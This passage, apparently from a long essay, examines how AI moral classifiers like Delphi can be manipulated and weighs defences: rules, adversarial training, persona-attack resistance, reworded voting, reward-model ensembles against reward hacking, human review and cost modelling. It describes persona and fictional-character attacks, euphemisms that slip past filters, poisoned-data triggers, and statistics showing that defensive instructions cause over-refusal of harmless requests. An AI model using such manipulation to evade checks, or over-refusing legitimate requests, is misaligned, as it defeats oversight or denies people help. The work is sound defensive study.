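The example is a convincing case against averaging, but that case doesn't depend on the absence of moral facts. If most people in those places are wrong about the Roma, there is a moral fact they are wrong about, and averaging fails because their errors lean the same way. The average guess about the ox would also have failed if everyone had learned to judge weight from scales that read too low.

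Talat and colleagues also object that a moral judgement is a claim about how things ought to be, so a system that issues one creates or reinforces a norm, whatever its makers intend. In their view, societies revise norms through open disagreement, as they did over slavery and homosexuality. A model of existing opinion relies on the majority's views without giving anyone a way to take part or object, which they call "populism without democracy".

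This objection is strong against a system that decides moral questions for people, but weaker against one that only adds an opinion, because people can argue with an opinion. An advice column also reinforces norms, and readers write in to disagree with it. But a column has some thousands of readers, while a popular chatbot may give the same view privately to millions of people who never see each other's objections.

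### How Delphi's makers reply

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a description of people's opinions. This answers the objection that they treat the majority view as truth, but not the objection about authority. They also call the training data a "textbook" and propose using it to teach morality to AI systems, which makes the description look like instruction. Talat and colleagues object that a descriptive model doesn't need a textbook.

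Rawls, whose 1951 proposal inspired Delphi's method, later offered a better answer to the problem of shared prejudice. He argued that ethics has to "work from both ends". People start with judgements about particular cases and with general principles, and revise each in light of the other. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. People can reject a popular prejudice because it conflicts with a principle of equal treatment, or revise a principle because a clear judgement about a case shows it is too crude. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi supplies only the judgements, and propose adding principles to correct its systematic biases.

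That could prevent a model from approving of discrimination against the Roma, but someone has to choose the principles. Jiang and colleagues see an advantage in learning from many people's judgements, because researchers then rely less on their own values. Adding principles gives up some of that advantage and again raises Talat's question about who had a say.

Adjusting principles to fit judgements could also carry framing effects into the principles. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) describes an earlier experiment with Cushman on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. The doctrine would explain why pushing a man in front of the boxcar is worse than diverting it. Of the philosophers who saw the diverting case first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared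 with 46% of those who saw the pushing case first. When the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, the figures were 70% and 28%. Schwitzgebel suspects that many philosophers chose a principle to justify judgements that the order had influenced.

The 2015 experiment did not reproduce this result. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine at nearly the same rate in both orders (59% when the diverting case came first and 62% when it came second). The evidence that order affects judgements about cases is much stronger than the evidence that it affects which principles people endorse, so the threat to Rawls's method is still speculative.

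Jiang and colleagues also argue that machines already make choices with moral consequences, for example when they screen job applicants or drive cars. They think these systems are too fast, widespread and complex for regulation and human supervision to control fully, and so need some moral information of their own. Talat and colleagues compare safety measures to seat belts, which prevent injuries without any understanding of ethics.

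The seat belt is a good model only where designers can name the danger in advance. For example, a program that screens applicants can ignore their age. Nobody can list every harmful request a chatbot will receive, so something has to sort those requests, and a learned classifier may do it better than a list of banned words. This argument supports a moral classifier only as one part of a system with other safeguards, and it gives people no reason to accept the classifier's answers about their own quarrels.

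### Belief, deference and use as a signal

Much of this disagreement comes from treating trust as a single thing. Suppose a charity receives hundreds of complaints about its volunteers, and a classifier labels one volunteer's conduct wrong. The manager might believe the verdict. She might defer to it and dismiss the volunteer without judging the case herself. Or she might use it as a signal to read that complaint first.

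A footballer can defer to a referee's decision while believing that it is mistaken. Believing a verdict doesn't always justify deferring to it either, since the manager might be almost certain that the volunteer is guilty and still owe him a hearing. Using a verdict as a signal requires less than belief or deference, because the manager benefits if the complaints the classifier labels "wrong" are serious more often than the rest.

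| Objection | Believing the verdict | Deferring to it | Using it as a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant wording changes verdicts | Needs support from other evidence | Strong objection when the stakes are high | Objection only if the verdicts no longer track the facts |
| Copies share the same flaws | Agreement between copies adds little | Strong objection, since one mistake affects everyone | Objection if someone can exploit the flaw widely |
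| People can retry cheaply and privately | Approval may be worthless | Strong objection | Approval may be worthless, but condemnation can still help |
| Nobody can hold the model to account | No direct objection | Strong objection | Weak objection if a person decides and answers for it |
| Pooled opinion lacks moral authority | Objection to treating it as right, but not as a prediction of opinion | Strong objection | Weak objection if people can contest the result |

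Every objection is a reason not to defer to the classifier, and two of them would still apply if it were always right. A volunteer dismissed by an infallible machine would still have had no chance to contest the decision with someone responsible for it. Better accuracy can therefore give people more reason to believe a classifier's judgements without giving them much more reason to defer to it.

None of the objections rules out every use of the classifier as a signal, but a signal can have more influence than intended. If the manager has time to read only the complaints labelled wrong, the labels in effect determine which complaints are dismissed. If she sees the label before reading a complaint, it may influence her more than she notices, as ChatGPT's advice did with Krügel's participants. And if the classifier labels the same conduct wrong more often when the volunteer is poor, poor volunteers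 will face more investigations even though a person makes every final decision.

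## Ways to make the judge harder to manipulate, and what they cost

Developers can make a moral classifier harder to manipulate by repairing its training data, adding explicit rules, training it on attacks, combining several judgements, or sending doubtful cases to a person. Each defence works against some kinds of manipulation but not others. Most also reduce accuracy on ordinary cases or require more computing time or human work.

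### Repairing the training data

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi+ to fill gaps and correct prejudices in Delphi's training data. About 59,000 of the 78,131 demo queries they added concerned gender, race or another social identity. At least three annotators checked Delphi's answer to each query, producing about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs to use alongside the Norm Bank.

The new data reduced failures on the human-rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%, and from 0.2% to 0.1% when "should" was added to the prompts. We would expect the largest improvement on this test, because both the test and most of the new data concern identity. The lower failure rates don't show that Delphi+ was harder to sway with an excuse or a flattering description.

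The main drawback was the human work required, which a developer has to repeat whenever users find another neglected topic. The annotators also saw Delphi's answer before giving their own, so they may have accepted some answers they wouldn't have given unprompted. Jiang and colleagues chose which topics to add, but crowdworkers still supplied the verdicts, so any prejudice that most of them shared would remain after the repair.

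### Adding rules

DelphiHYBRID combines Delphi's verdicts with moral rules. It mainly addresses unusual wordings and combinations of acts, such as "mass genocide for greater good", which Delphi classified as neutral.

The system first collects several judgements of the same case. GPT-3 rewords the case, and a parser splits it into a main act ("mass genocide") and the rest ("achieve a greater good"). Delphi judges the original, the rewordings and the parts. A separate model called COMET, trained on 1.33 million pieces of common-sense knowledge, infers what the act probably involves and leads to. The system then looks for morally important terms in COMET's inferences and applies rules that each add a verdict. These rules are based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill".

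These verdicts form a graph, with a line between any two that contradict each other. The system then chooses which verdicts to keep by maximising:

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it. Each line in the graph has its own xᵢⱼ, which is 1 unless the system keeps both of the contradictory verdicts. The weight wᵢ is 3 for Delphi's verdicts on the original case and its rewordings, and 1 for the others. Dropping a verdict therefore loses its weight but gains one point for each contradiction it removes. The final answer is the majority view among the remaining verdicts.

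In the genocide example, Delphi's verdict is neutral on the original case and positive on "achieve a greater good". The other nine verdicts are negative: two on rewordings, one on the main act and six from rules. If the neutral verdict contradicts all nine, dropping it loses 3 points and gains 9, so the system drops it and answers that the act is wrong.

A majority vote would have given the same answer, by nine verdicts to two. The example therefore shows the benefit of judging a case in several ways, but not that the search for consistency adds anything. The search could make a difference when the verdicts are more evenly divided.

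DelphiHYBRID's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on morally charged cases from the demo and 2.0% lower on ordinary Norm Bank cases. If these are percentage points, DelphiHYBRID gets more cases right overall only when more than about 35% of them are morally charged. If only 5% are, it is worth using when a mistake on a morally charged case is at least about ten times as bad as a mistake on an ordinary one.

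The 3.7% may overstate how well the system would resist new attacks. The people who typed those cases were using Delphi, so they could not look for DelphiHYBRID's mistakes. The team also chose topics that were hard for Delphi, and a system with somewhat different weaknesses would tend to do better on them.

DelphiHYBRID also needs more computation. In the genocide example, it ran Delphi five times instead of once, and it also ran GPT-3 and COMET. In return, a developer can see which verdicts produced an answer and correct a faulty rule, which is much harder with a network of 11 billion parameters. But the rules depend on what COMET infers from the description. If a euphemism keeps COMET from inferring that someone is killed, the rule against killing probably won't help.

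### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, people or programs search for a model's mistakes, and developers add those mistakes to its training data. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tested this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). A language model suggested the next sentence of a story, and a classifier was meant to reject any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. The task was much narrower than moral judgement, and the researchers chose it partly because people could easily recognise a failure.

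The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled story extracts. Contractors then wrote descriptions of injuries that it failed to detect, and GPT-3 reworded them. In a third round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. The three rounds added 18,910 training examples. The researchers removed the same number of ordinary examples, so any improvement came from the kind of data rather than the amount.

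After this training, contractors took an average of 44 minutes to find a new failure without the tool, up from 20, and 26 minutes with it, up from 13. The remaining failures tended to be less blatant.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this improvement. On randomly chosen story extracts, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training.

The researchers also had the classifier reject any sentence that scored above about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. At this strict threshold, it wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. The rate was almost the same before the adversarial training, so the threshold caused these false alarms.

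They did little damage because the language model could suggest another sentence, whereas a public forum couldn't replace a rejected post. When people compared filtered and unfiltered sentences, they preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The system rejected 50% to 60% of the suggestions, so it typically needed at least two for each sentence it kept.

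Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a blog post about the project, suggests several reasons why the project didn't achieve more. The team retrained the classifier only a few times. The contractors were told to get the lowest possible score, which encouraged them to submit borderline injuries instead of obvious ones. The classifier also sometimes misinterpreted the story. In one case, a character would be crushed if a timer ran out, and the classifier didn't infer an injury from the timer running out. More capable models probably make fewer such mistakes. The problem with the instructions could easily recur with a moral classifier, because borderline cases are easier to find than clear wrongs that it approves.

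### Moral training and personas

Another attack is to tell a model to adopt a persona that disregards morality. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) tested whether moral training protects against this. In the main experiments, the open model Gemma-2-27B played repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players do better if they cooperate but each is tempted to betray the other. Its reward combined its winnings with a score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the quality of its moral reasoning. In a quarter of the games, its instructions included a persona attack.

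Singh then gave the model 205 moral scenarios, each with four choices. Every choice had a score for harm, deception and other wrongs, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The table shows how much five kinds of attack raised the average score, and how accurately the model labelled 200 cases from ETHICS.

| Training | Rise in score under attack | ETHICS accuracy, no attack | ETHICS accuracy, average under attack |
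|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.175 | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| Random reward, with attacks | 0.168 | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Moral reward, with attacks | 0.030 | 67.9% | 70.4% |

The random reward gave almost no protection even though training included the same attacks, so exposure to attacks is not enough. It may not be necessary either, because in a smaller test of 30 scenarios, a version trained with the moral reward and no attacks did about as well as one trained with both. Attacks raised its score by 0.031, compared with 0.162 for the untrained model, and its ETHICS accuracy was 66.5%.

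These comparisons don't prove that the reward had to be moral. A judge that consistently rewarded something else, such as careful planning, might also have made the model more stable. Singh acknowledges that the study didn't test this or check Claude's scores against human moral judgements.

The ETHICS results are discouraging for anyone who wants to use the morally trained model as a judge. The training helped the model choose well under pressure but made it worse at labelling acts right or wrong, with or without an attack. The attacks hardly affected the untrained model's overall accuracy, which stayed above the trained model's under all five.

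The protection was also incomplete. Asking the morally trained model to play a named fictional character raised its score from 0.045 to 0.167, although the untrained model reached 0.280 under the same attack. Moral training gave a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma no protection against this attack. Under some attacks, the smaller model also failed to give readable answers to most ETHICS questions.

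Singh also took the average difference between the trained and untrained models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads) at one layer and added it to the untrained model's activations. This reduced the rise under attack to 0.054, while ETHICS accuracy fell only to 74.5%. The method gave 83% of the protection that training gave, with about a third of the loss in accuracy. But Singh chose the strength of the adjustment that worked best on these same scenarios, so the benefit would probably be smaller on new ones.

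### Changing the instructions

A developer can instead change only the model's instructions, which takes very little work. Singh tried adding a safety warning before the persona attack. When the persona was a named fictional character, the warning lowered the 27-billion-parameter models' scores by 1% to 14%. It made two smaller models' scores worse in six of eight comparisons.

Thomas and colleagues measured how different instructions affected refusals of disguised harmful requests and of harmless requests. Refusals are only an indirect guide to moral verdicts, but the results show how a defence can produce false alarms.

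| Model | Instructions | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Plain | 10% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Appeal to values | 5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Assigned role | 21% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Appeal to values | 11% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | Assigned role | 30% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Thought experiment | 16% | 4% |

If 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, switching DeepSeek from the assigned role to the appeal to values would prevent one harmful answer and cause about 218 more refusals of harmless requests.

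For GPT-4.1, the thought experiment stopped nearly half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, with hardly any extra refusals. But it used about 7,000 tokens per request, versus about 2,000 for instructions with worked examples. It was also one of the two styles that performed worst when moral cases were slightly edited, so a developer who adopted it to resist disguised requests could make the model's moral verdicts less reliable.

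### Voting over several wordings

The system can defend against misleading descriptions by rewording the case several times and taking the majority verdict, which gives the user less control over what the classifier reads.

Suppose the classifier is wrong about each of five rewordings 20% of the time, independently. The majority is wrong if at least three of the verdicts are wrong:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

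A wrongdoer who keeps submitting new descriptions would then need about 17 attempts on average to get approval, compared with five if the classifier judged each description only once.

But if a flaw affects all five rewordings equally, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. The real error rate is probably between these two cases. Suppose a shared flaw makes all five verdicts wrong in 10% of cases, and in the other cases each verdict is independently wrong 11.1% of the time. Each single verdict is still wrong 20% of the time, but the majority is wrong 11% of the time. Adding more rewordings can't bring the majority's error rate below 10%.

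Rewording can remove a misleading phrase such as "if I really want to". It might also break up the exact phrase that activates a hidden trigger from poisoned training data. It can't restore a fact that the user left out, as when the man forgot to mention the three months in his brother's spare room.

The rewordings can also introduce errors. Changing a story's point of view flipped about a quarter of verdicts in the Reddit experiments, so the system should keep the original point of view. It must also produce and judge five versions of every case, which takes at least five times as much computing as judging the case once.

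### Combining several judges

A developer can also use an ensemble, which combines the scores of several models. This mainly addresses overoptimisation, because an output that exploits one model's mistake may not score highly on the others.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores of five reward models. They used the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. To illustrate, the penalty could be half the variance, a measure of how much the scores differ.

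| Reply | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | All 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Harmful, fools one model | Four 0.2, one 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Harmful, fools all five | All 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaging ranks the reply that fools one model slightly above the acceptable one, while the other two methods rank the acceptable one higher. None of the three methods helps if the reply fools every model.

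Like Gao's team, Coste and colleagues used a larger "gold" reward model to stand in for human opinion. They searched among up to 12,500 replies. The ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when the researchers made 25% of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement between annotators. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement among its reward models prevented overoptimisation in both settings, but averaging their scores did not prevent it when the labels were noisy.

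With reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times as large to prevent overoptimisation, and it noticeably reduced quality. Training five reward models took only modest extra compute because they all started from the same pretrained model, but a developer still has to run all five to score each reply.

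Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human labels. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five separately pretrained models. The reward models were nearly equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 replies in the summarisation and dialogue tasks, they disagreed more than half the time.

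An ensemble is useful because its members disagree. Reward models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same replies, so ensembles of separately pretrained models worked better. They also cost much more, because pretraining is usually the most expensive stage of training.

Even these ensembles did not eliminate the problem. In one example, all the reward models gave a good score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question. Summaries became too short when optimised for factual accuracy and too long when optimised for quality. Moral classifiers trained on the same annotators' judgements could likewise share a prejudice, even if they were pretrained separately.

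The difference between the two studies may come from their labels. Coste's team picked at random which labels to make wrong, but people's mistakes are often biased in one direction, and every model in an ensemble can learn the same bias. Both teams also used other learned models to measure the results, so they could have missed errors that those models shared with the ensemble.

The models' scores are also hard to compare, because standard training on pairs of replies teaches a reward model only how much better one reply is than another for the same request. One model might therefore score every reply to a request five points higher than another model does. The lowest score would then always come from the second model. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero.

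*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several alternatives that need less compute. The models in an ensemble can share most of their network and differ only in the final layer that produces the score. They can also share a network but each have small trainable additions, which resisted reward hacking better in one comparison. The parameters of several reward models can also be averaged into one model, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. Sharing parts saves compute but makes the models more likely to have the same flaws. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the versions using small additions or averaged parameters had varied only the fine-tuning, not the pretraining.

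### Sending doubtful cases to a person

A system can also abstain, giving no verdict and passing the case to a person. It can judge several rewordings of a case and abstain if the verdicts disagree. Judging the same text repeatedly is simpler but misses some fragile cases, as it did in the Reddit experiments.

The table compares three rules on 1,000 cases, using the two voting examples above. It shows how many cases go to a person under each rule and how many wrong verdicts the system still gives by itself.

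| Rule for five verdicts | Independent errors: sent | Independent errors: still wrong | Shared flaw: sent | Shared flaw: still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the majority | 0 | 58 | 0 | 110 |
| Send cases that split 3–2 | 256 | 7 | 88 | 101 |
| Send every case that isn't unanimous | 672 | Fewer than 1 | 401 | 100 |

If the errors are independent, sending about a quarter of the cases to a person prevents most of the wrong verdicts. But if there is a shared flaw, people can review 401 cases and the system will still give 100 wrong verdicts, because its verdicts on those 100 are unanimous. A skilled manipulator will look for this kind of flaw, so the developer also needs to send a random sample of unanimous cases to a person.

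Thomas and colleagues used a similar procedure to label whether chatbots had refused a request. Two automated judges, a language model and a simple pattern-matching program, labelled 8,559 responses. People then checked 1,413 of them (16.5%), chosen because the judges disagreed or the response had features of a borderline case. They overruled the language model in 26.1% of the completed checks. Common mistakes involved responses in which the chatbot refused and then helped anyway.

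The language model agreed with the final labels 95.8% of the time. This probably overstates its accuracy, since the final labels for unchecked responses presumably came from the automated judges. If both judges made the same mistake on a response and nothing else marked it as borderline, nobody would have caught the mistake.

Human review becomes expensive when there are many cases. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a developer might be able to pay people to examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions in use. If a system gave 100 million verdicts a year and people reviewed 16.5% of them for 30 seconds each, the reviews would take 137,500 hours, or a year's work for about 80 full-time reviewers. Complicated disputes would probably take longer than 30 seconds to review.

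Reviewers would also get unusually difficult cases. When Jiang and colleagues prepared the demo cases for testing DelphiHYBRID, they asked five annotators about each one and treated it as ambiguous if any of them disagreed. On ambiguous cases, a single reviewer may replace the model's arbitrary answer with their own. Review is more useful if the reviewer can ask for missing facts or hear from the other side, but that takes much longer.

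People whose cases go to human review have to wait, even if they did nothing wrong. If the classifier is less consistent about unfamiliar customs or dialects, people with those customs or dialects will wait more often. An attacker could make the delays worse by submitting many borderline cases. The developer can limit the queue by sending fewer cases to reviewers, but then the system will decide more doubtful cases by itself.

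A chatbot that gives advice about family quarrels usually has no reviewer to consult. If it abstains, the user has to ask someone else or decide alone.

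## How to weigh usefulness against manipulation

To decide whether a manipulable classifier is worth using, you can add up the benefit of catching wrongful actions, subtract the harm from false alarms, and compare the result with what you would get without the classifier. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast radiotherapy, credits this way of scoring predictions to Peirce.

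Take an invented example. A company's staff propose 10,000 actions a year, and a filter reads each description and either approves the action or stops it. Of these actions, 200 are wrongful. The filter catches 90% of wrongful actions when the description is plain and 10% when somebody has manipulated it. It also wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 acceptable actions. Catching a wrongful action is worth 100, and a false alarm costs 2 because it only delays someone's work. If a is the share of wrongful actions with manipulated descriptions, the net value is:

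100 × 200 × [0.9 × (1 − a) + 0.1 × a] − 2 × 490 = 17,020 − 16,000a

| Option | Wrongful actions caught | Accuracy | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, nobody manipulates | 180 | 94.9% | 17,020 |
| Filter, half of wrongdoers manipulate | 100 | 94.1% | 9,020 |
| Filter, every wrongdoer manipulates | 20 | 93.3% | 1,020 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 98.0% | 0 |
| Flag everything | 200 | 2.0% | 400 |

Manipulation can destroy 94% of the filter's value while lowering its accuracy by less than two percentage points. Flagging nothing has the highest accuracy in the table, even though it achieves nothing. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) surveyed papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy, which treats both kinds of error as equally serious, was still the most common measure at two of them.

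Compared with no check at all, the filter has a positive value even if every wrongdoer manipulates it. Suppose instead that there was already a human check that caught 30% of wrongful actions with no false alarms. That check was worth 6,000, so the net gain from replacing it with the filter is 11,020 − 16,000a, which is negative when a is above about 0.69.

The comparison should also account for people who fool the human check. If the human check catches only 20% of wrongful actions with manipulated descriptions, the net gain becomes 11,020 − 14,000a, and the filter is better as long as a is below about 0.79.

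### Why people start to manipulate

If *a* is measured before a filter goes into use, it may be close to zero, because nobody has a reason to manipulate the filter yet. Research on adversarial classification treats the choice to manipulate as part of the problem. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs and rewards. The adversary disguises a message only if fooling the filter is worth more than the disguise costs. A spammer won't change an email so much that it no longer sells the product.

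*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) extended this approach to people who aren't necessarily malicious, such as applicants to a school. If the school favours children from homes with many books, for example, parents can buy books that nobody reads. In the paper's model, one player publishes a classifier, and the other sees it and may change their input before it is judged. The second player gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost of the change, so someone who would otherwise be rejected makes the change only if it costs less than 2.

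In the company example, manipulating the description raises a wrongdoer's chance of approval from 10% to 90%. If approval is worth V to them, they manipulate when 0.8V exceeds the cost. Suppose V is spread evenly between 0 and 100 across the 200 wrongdoers, and finding a wording that works costs 40. Those with V above 50 manipulate, so a is 0.5, and the filter beats the human check by 3,020. If somebody then posts a list of effective phrases and the cost drops to 4, everyone with V above 5 manipulates. That raises a to 0.95, and the same filter is now worse than the human check by 4,180.

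For the same reason, making the filter better at catching plainly described wrongs may not help. Suppose an earlier version caught only 50% of them. Manipulation would then have raised the chance of approval by 40 percentage points instead of 80, so at a cost of 40 nobody would have gained from it. The earlier version would have caught 100 of the 200 wrongful actions, and the improved version catches the same number because half of the wrongdoers now disguise what they are doing.

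This kind of adaptation appears to have happened in a Colombian welfare programme that used a poverty score to decide who was eligible. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that when local officials received the scoring algorithm, a sharp jump in the number of households appeared exactly at the eligibility line. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that people manipulated more when they had more to gain.

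Keeping the rule secret makes manipulation harder, but Hardt and colleagues warn that the details may leak and that outsiders can often infer them from the classifier's decisions. People can also ask a language model how to respond to a published decision rule, a case that *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) considers. A wrongdoer could ask one to rewrite a description, which may take almost no effort.

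These models can also overestimate manipulation. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) criticises the usual assumption that people know the classifier perfectly and respond in the best possible way. Real people sometimes put effort into changes that hurt them, as the narrators who insisted on their innocence would have done in the Reddit experiments. Many people who have done wrong are honest and will not try to manipulate the classifier at all. But anyone who finds wording that works can share it, so early failures are weak evidence that the value of a will stay low.

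A penalty for misdescribing an action can help. If manipulators face a 10% chance of discovery and a penalty of 250, the expected cost of manipulating rises by 25. Even with the list of phrases available, a then falls from 0.95 to about 0.64, and the filter is again slightly better than the human check. Penalising everyone the filter flags is less useful, because it gives people who go ahead with a wrongful action another reason to disguise it.

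Some people will respond to the filter by changing the action itself. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can do nothing, manipulate or really improve, and they tend to improve when improving is easy. An employee whose plan to share customers' data gets flagged might ask the customers for permission if that takes only an email. The formula leaves out this benefit.

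The company can't tell how large a is from the filter's output. If the number of wrongful actions caught falls from 180 to 20, staff may be behaving better or may have learned to fool the filter. To find out, the company has to have someone check a random sample of approved actions. In a sample of 2,000, it would expect about 4 wrongful actions if nobody manipulated the filter, and about 28 if a were at its break-even value of 0.69. A sample of 100 would probably contain one or none in either case.

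### Designing for the response

A developer can choose a rule that works well after people have responded to it. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) shows that, for classifiers that add up weighted features, the best response to gaming is to keep the weights and raise the pass mark by the largest number of points that a person would find it worthwhile to gain.

Suppose a moral classifier approves actions that score 60 or more, and clever wording can raise a score by up to 15 points before the effort outweighs the benefit. Suppose the pass mark is then raised to 75 to compensate. A wrongful action that scores 55 can reach only 70, so it fails. An acceptable action that scores 65 can reach 80 and pass, but only if the person uses clever wording. If they describe it plainly, the classifier wrongly rejects it. The higher pass mark relies on everyone gaming the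 rule when it benefits them, so it is a poor fit for a system whose honest users just say what they intend to do.

Another approach is to rely less on features that are easy to fake. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this in Kenya with 1,557 people and a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers first paid participants to change habits, such as how many texts they sent, to find out how hard each one was to manipulate. They then offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Only some participants saw the app's exact formula.

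Revealing the formula reduced the performance of standard rules by 23% on average, but rules designed to account for manipulation costs lost only about 8%. A later draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), reports losses of 17% and 6%. The adjusted rules lost less in both versions, but the exact size of their advantage is less certain.

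The appendix to the current version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), shows how much the adjustment reduces accuracy when nobody knows the formula. The table gives the researchers' predictions of the typical error for one rule, which estimates income.

| Rule | Formula secret | Formula revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.57 | $3.88 |
| Adjusted, using costs estimated from a survey | $3.58 | $3.64 |
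| Adjusted, using costs measured in the experiment | $3.58 | $3.59 |

Adjusting the rules lost about a cent of accuracy but avoided most of the damage. Asking people hypothetical questions about the costs gave about 80% of the benefit of measuring them, even though their answers were often far from the measured costs. For a rule that estimated intelligence, revealing the formula was predicted to make almost no difference, so adjusting it would help little.

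Moral classifiers should give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake. Adding "with everyone's best interests at heart" to a plan takes seconds, while forging a signed consent form takes effort and carries a risk. Where possible, a classifier should also read the material it is judging, not just a description of it. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network and noted that a spammer who removes a link to harmful software defeats the purpose of the message. Similarly, a blackmailer can't remove the threat from a letter without defeating its purpose, but can much more easily fool a filter that reads only the blackmailer's account of the letter, because the account can leave the threat out.

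*When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) separates the initial cost of a defence from its running costs and rewards. Suppose a defence costs the company 2,000 a year in total and raises the catch rate for manipulated descriptions from 10% to 50%. If a stays at 0.5, the filter catches another 40 wrongful actions, worth 4,000, for a net benefit of 2,000. But with the defence in place, manipulation raises the chance of approval by only 40 percentage points. If manipulation still costs 40, nobody has a reason to do it, and the filter catches 180 wrongful actions instead of 100. The net benefit is then 6,000. A later audit would find no manipulation, and the company might wrongly conclude that it never needed the defence.

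### Comparing options without a fixed price

The conclusions so far depend on treating one catch as worth 50 false alarms. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they compare a missed cancer with an unnecessary biopsy, and many use decision-curve analysis, which repeats the calculation for a range of exchange rates. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define the measure as:

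Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Sensitivity is the share of real cases the test catches, specificity is the share of healthy people it clears, and prevalence is how common the disease is. The weight w comes from the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk accepts nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, so w is 1/9. In the company example, w is 2/100, which means acting once the risk reaches about 2%. Without manipulation, the net benefit is 0.01702 catches per action, which is the 17,020 result in different units.

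A decision curve plots net benefit against the risk threshold and compares the test with treating everyone and treating no one. A classifier that people may manipulate needs a separate curve for each plausible value of a, because a single curve from ordinary test data covers only the level of manipulation in that data. Flores and colleagues likewise set aside changes in the data after deployment to focus on the costs of errors.

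The next table shows when the company's filter is better than both flagging nothing and flagging everything.

| Share of wrongdoers who manipulate | Filter is best if one catch is worth |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 to 466 false alarms |
| Half | 4.9 to 93 false alarms |
| All | 24.5 to 52 false alarms |

The lower limit is the number of false alarms the filter makes for each catch. The upper limit is the number of extra false alarms the company would get for each extra catch if it flagged everything instead. Without manipulation, people with very different values could agree to use the filter. If every wrongdoer manipulates the filter, it is the best of the three options only for people whose values fall in a narrow range.

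The same method can compare two settings of one filter. Suppose a stricter setting catches 97% of plain wrongs and 40% of disguised ones but flags 2,450 acceptable actions. Switching to it adds 140 false alarms per extra catch if nobody manipulates the filter, and 33 if everyone does. Since the company accepts up to 50, the stricter setting is better once a, the share of wrongs that are disguised, exceeds about 0.55.

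The burden of running the filter must also be subtracted from its value. To estimate that burden, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people you would put through a perfect test to find one real case. If the company would put at most 1,000 actions through a perfect filter to catch one wrong action, each check subtracts a thousandth of the value of a catch, or 0.1. Checking 10,000 actions therefore subtracts 1,000. That is a small part of the filter's value when it is worth 17,020, but when everyone manipulates, it reduces the value from 1,020 to 20.

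### The same filter in four roles

The filter's value also depends on what people do with its verdicts. In the table, "added warning" means staff still check every action and the filter flags some they missed. "Licence to act" means people ask the filter about their own plans and follow its verdict.

| Role | Compared with | Net gain | Everyone manipulates | Break-even a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added warning | The human check alone | 11,620 − 11,200a | 420 | None |
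| Sole gatekeeper | The human check it replaces | 11,020 − 16,000a | −4,980 | 0.69 |
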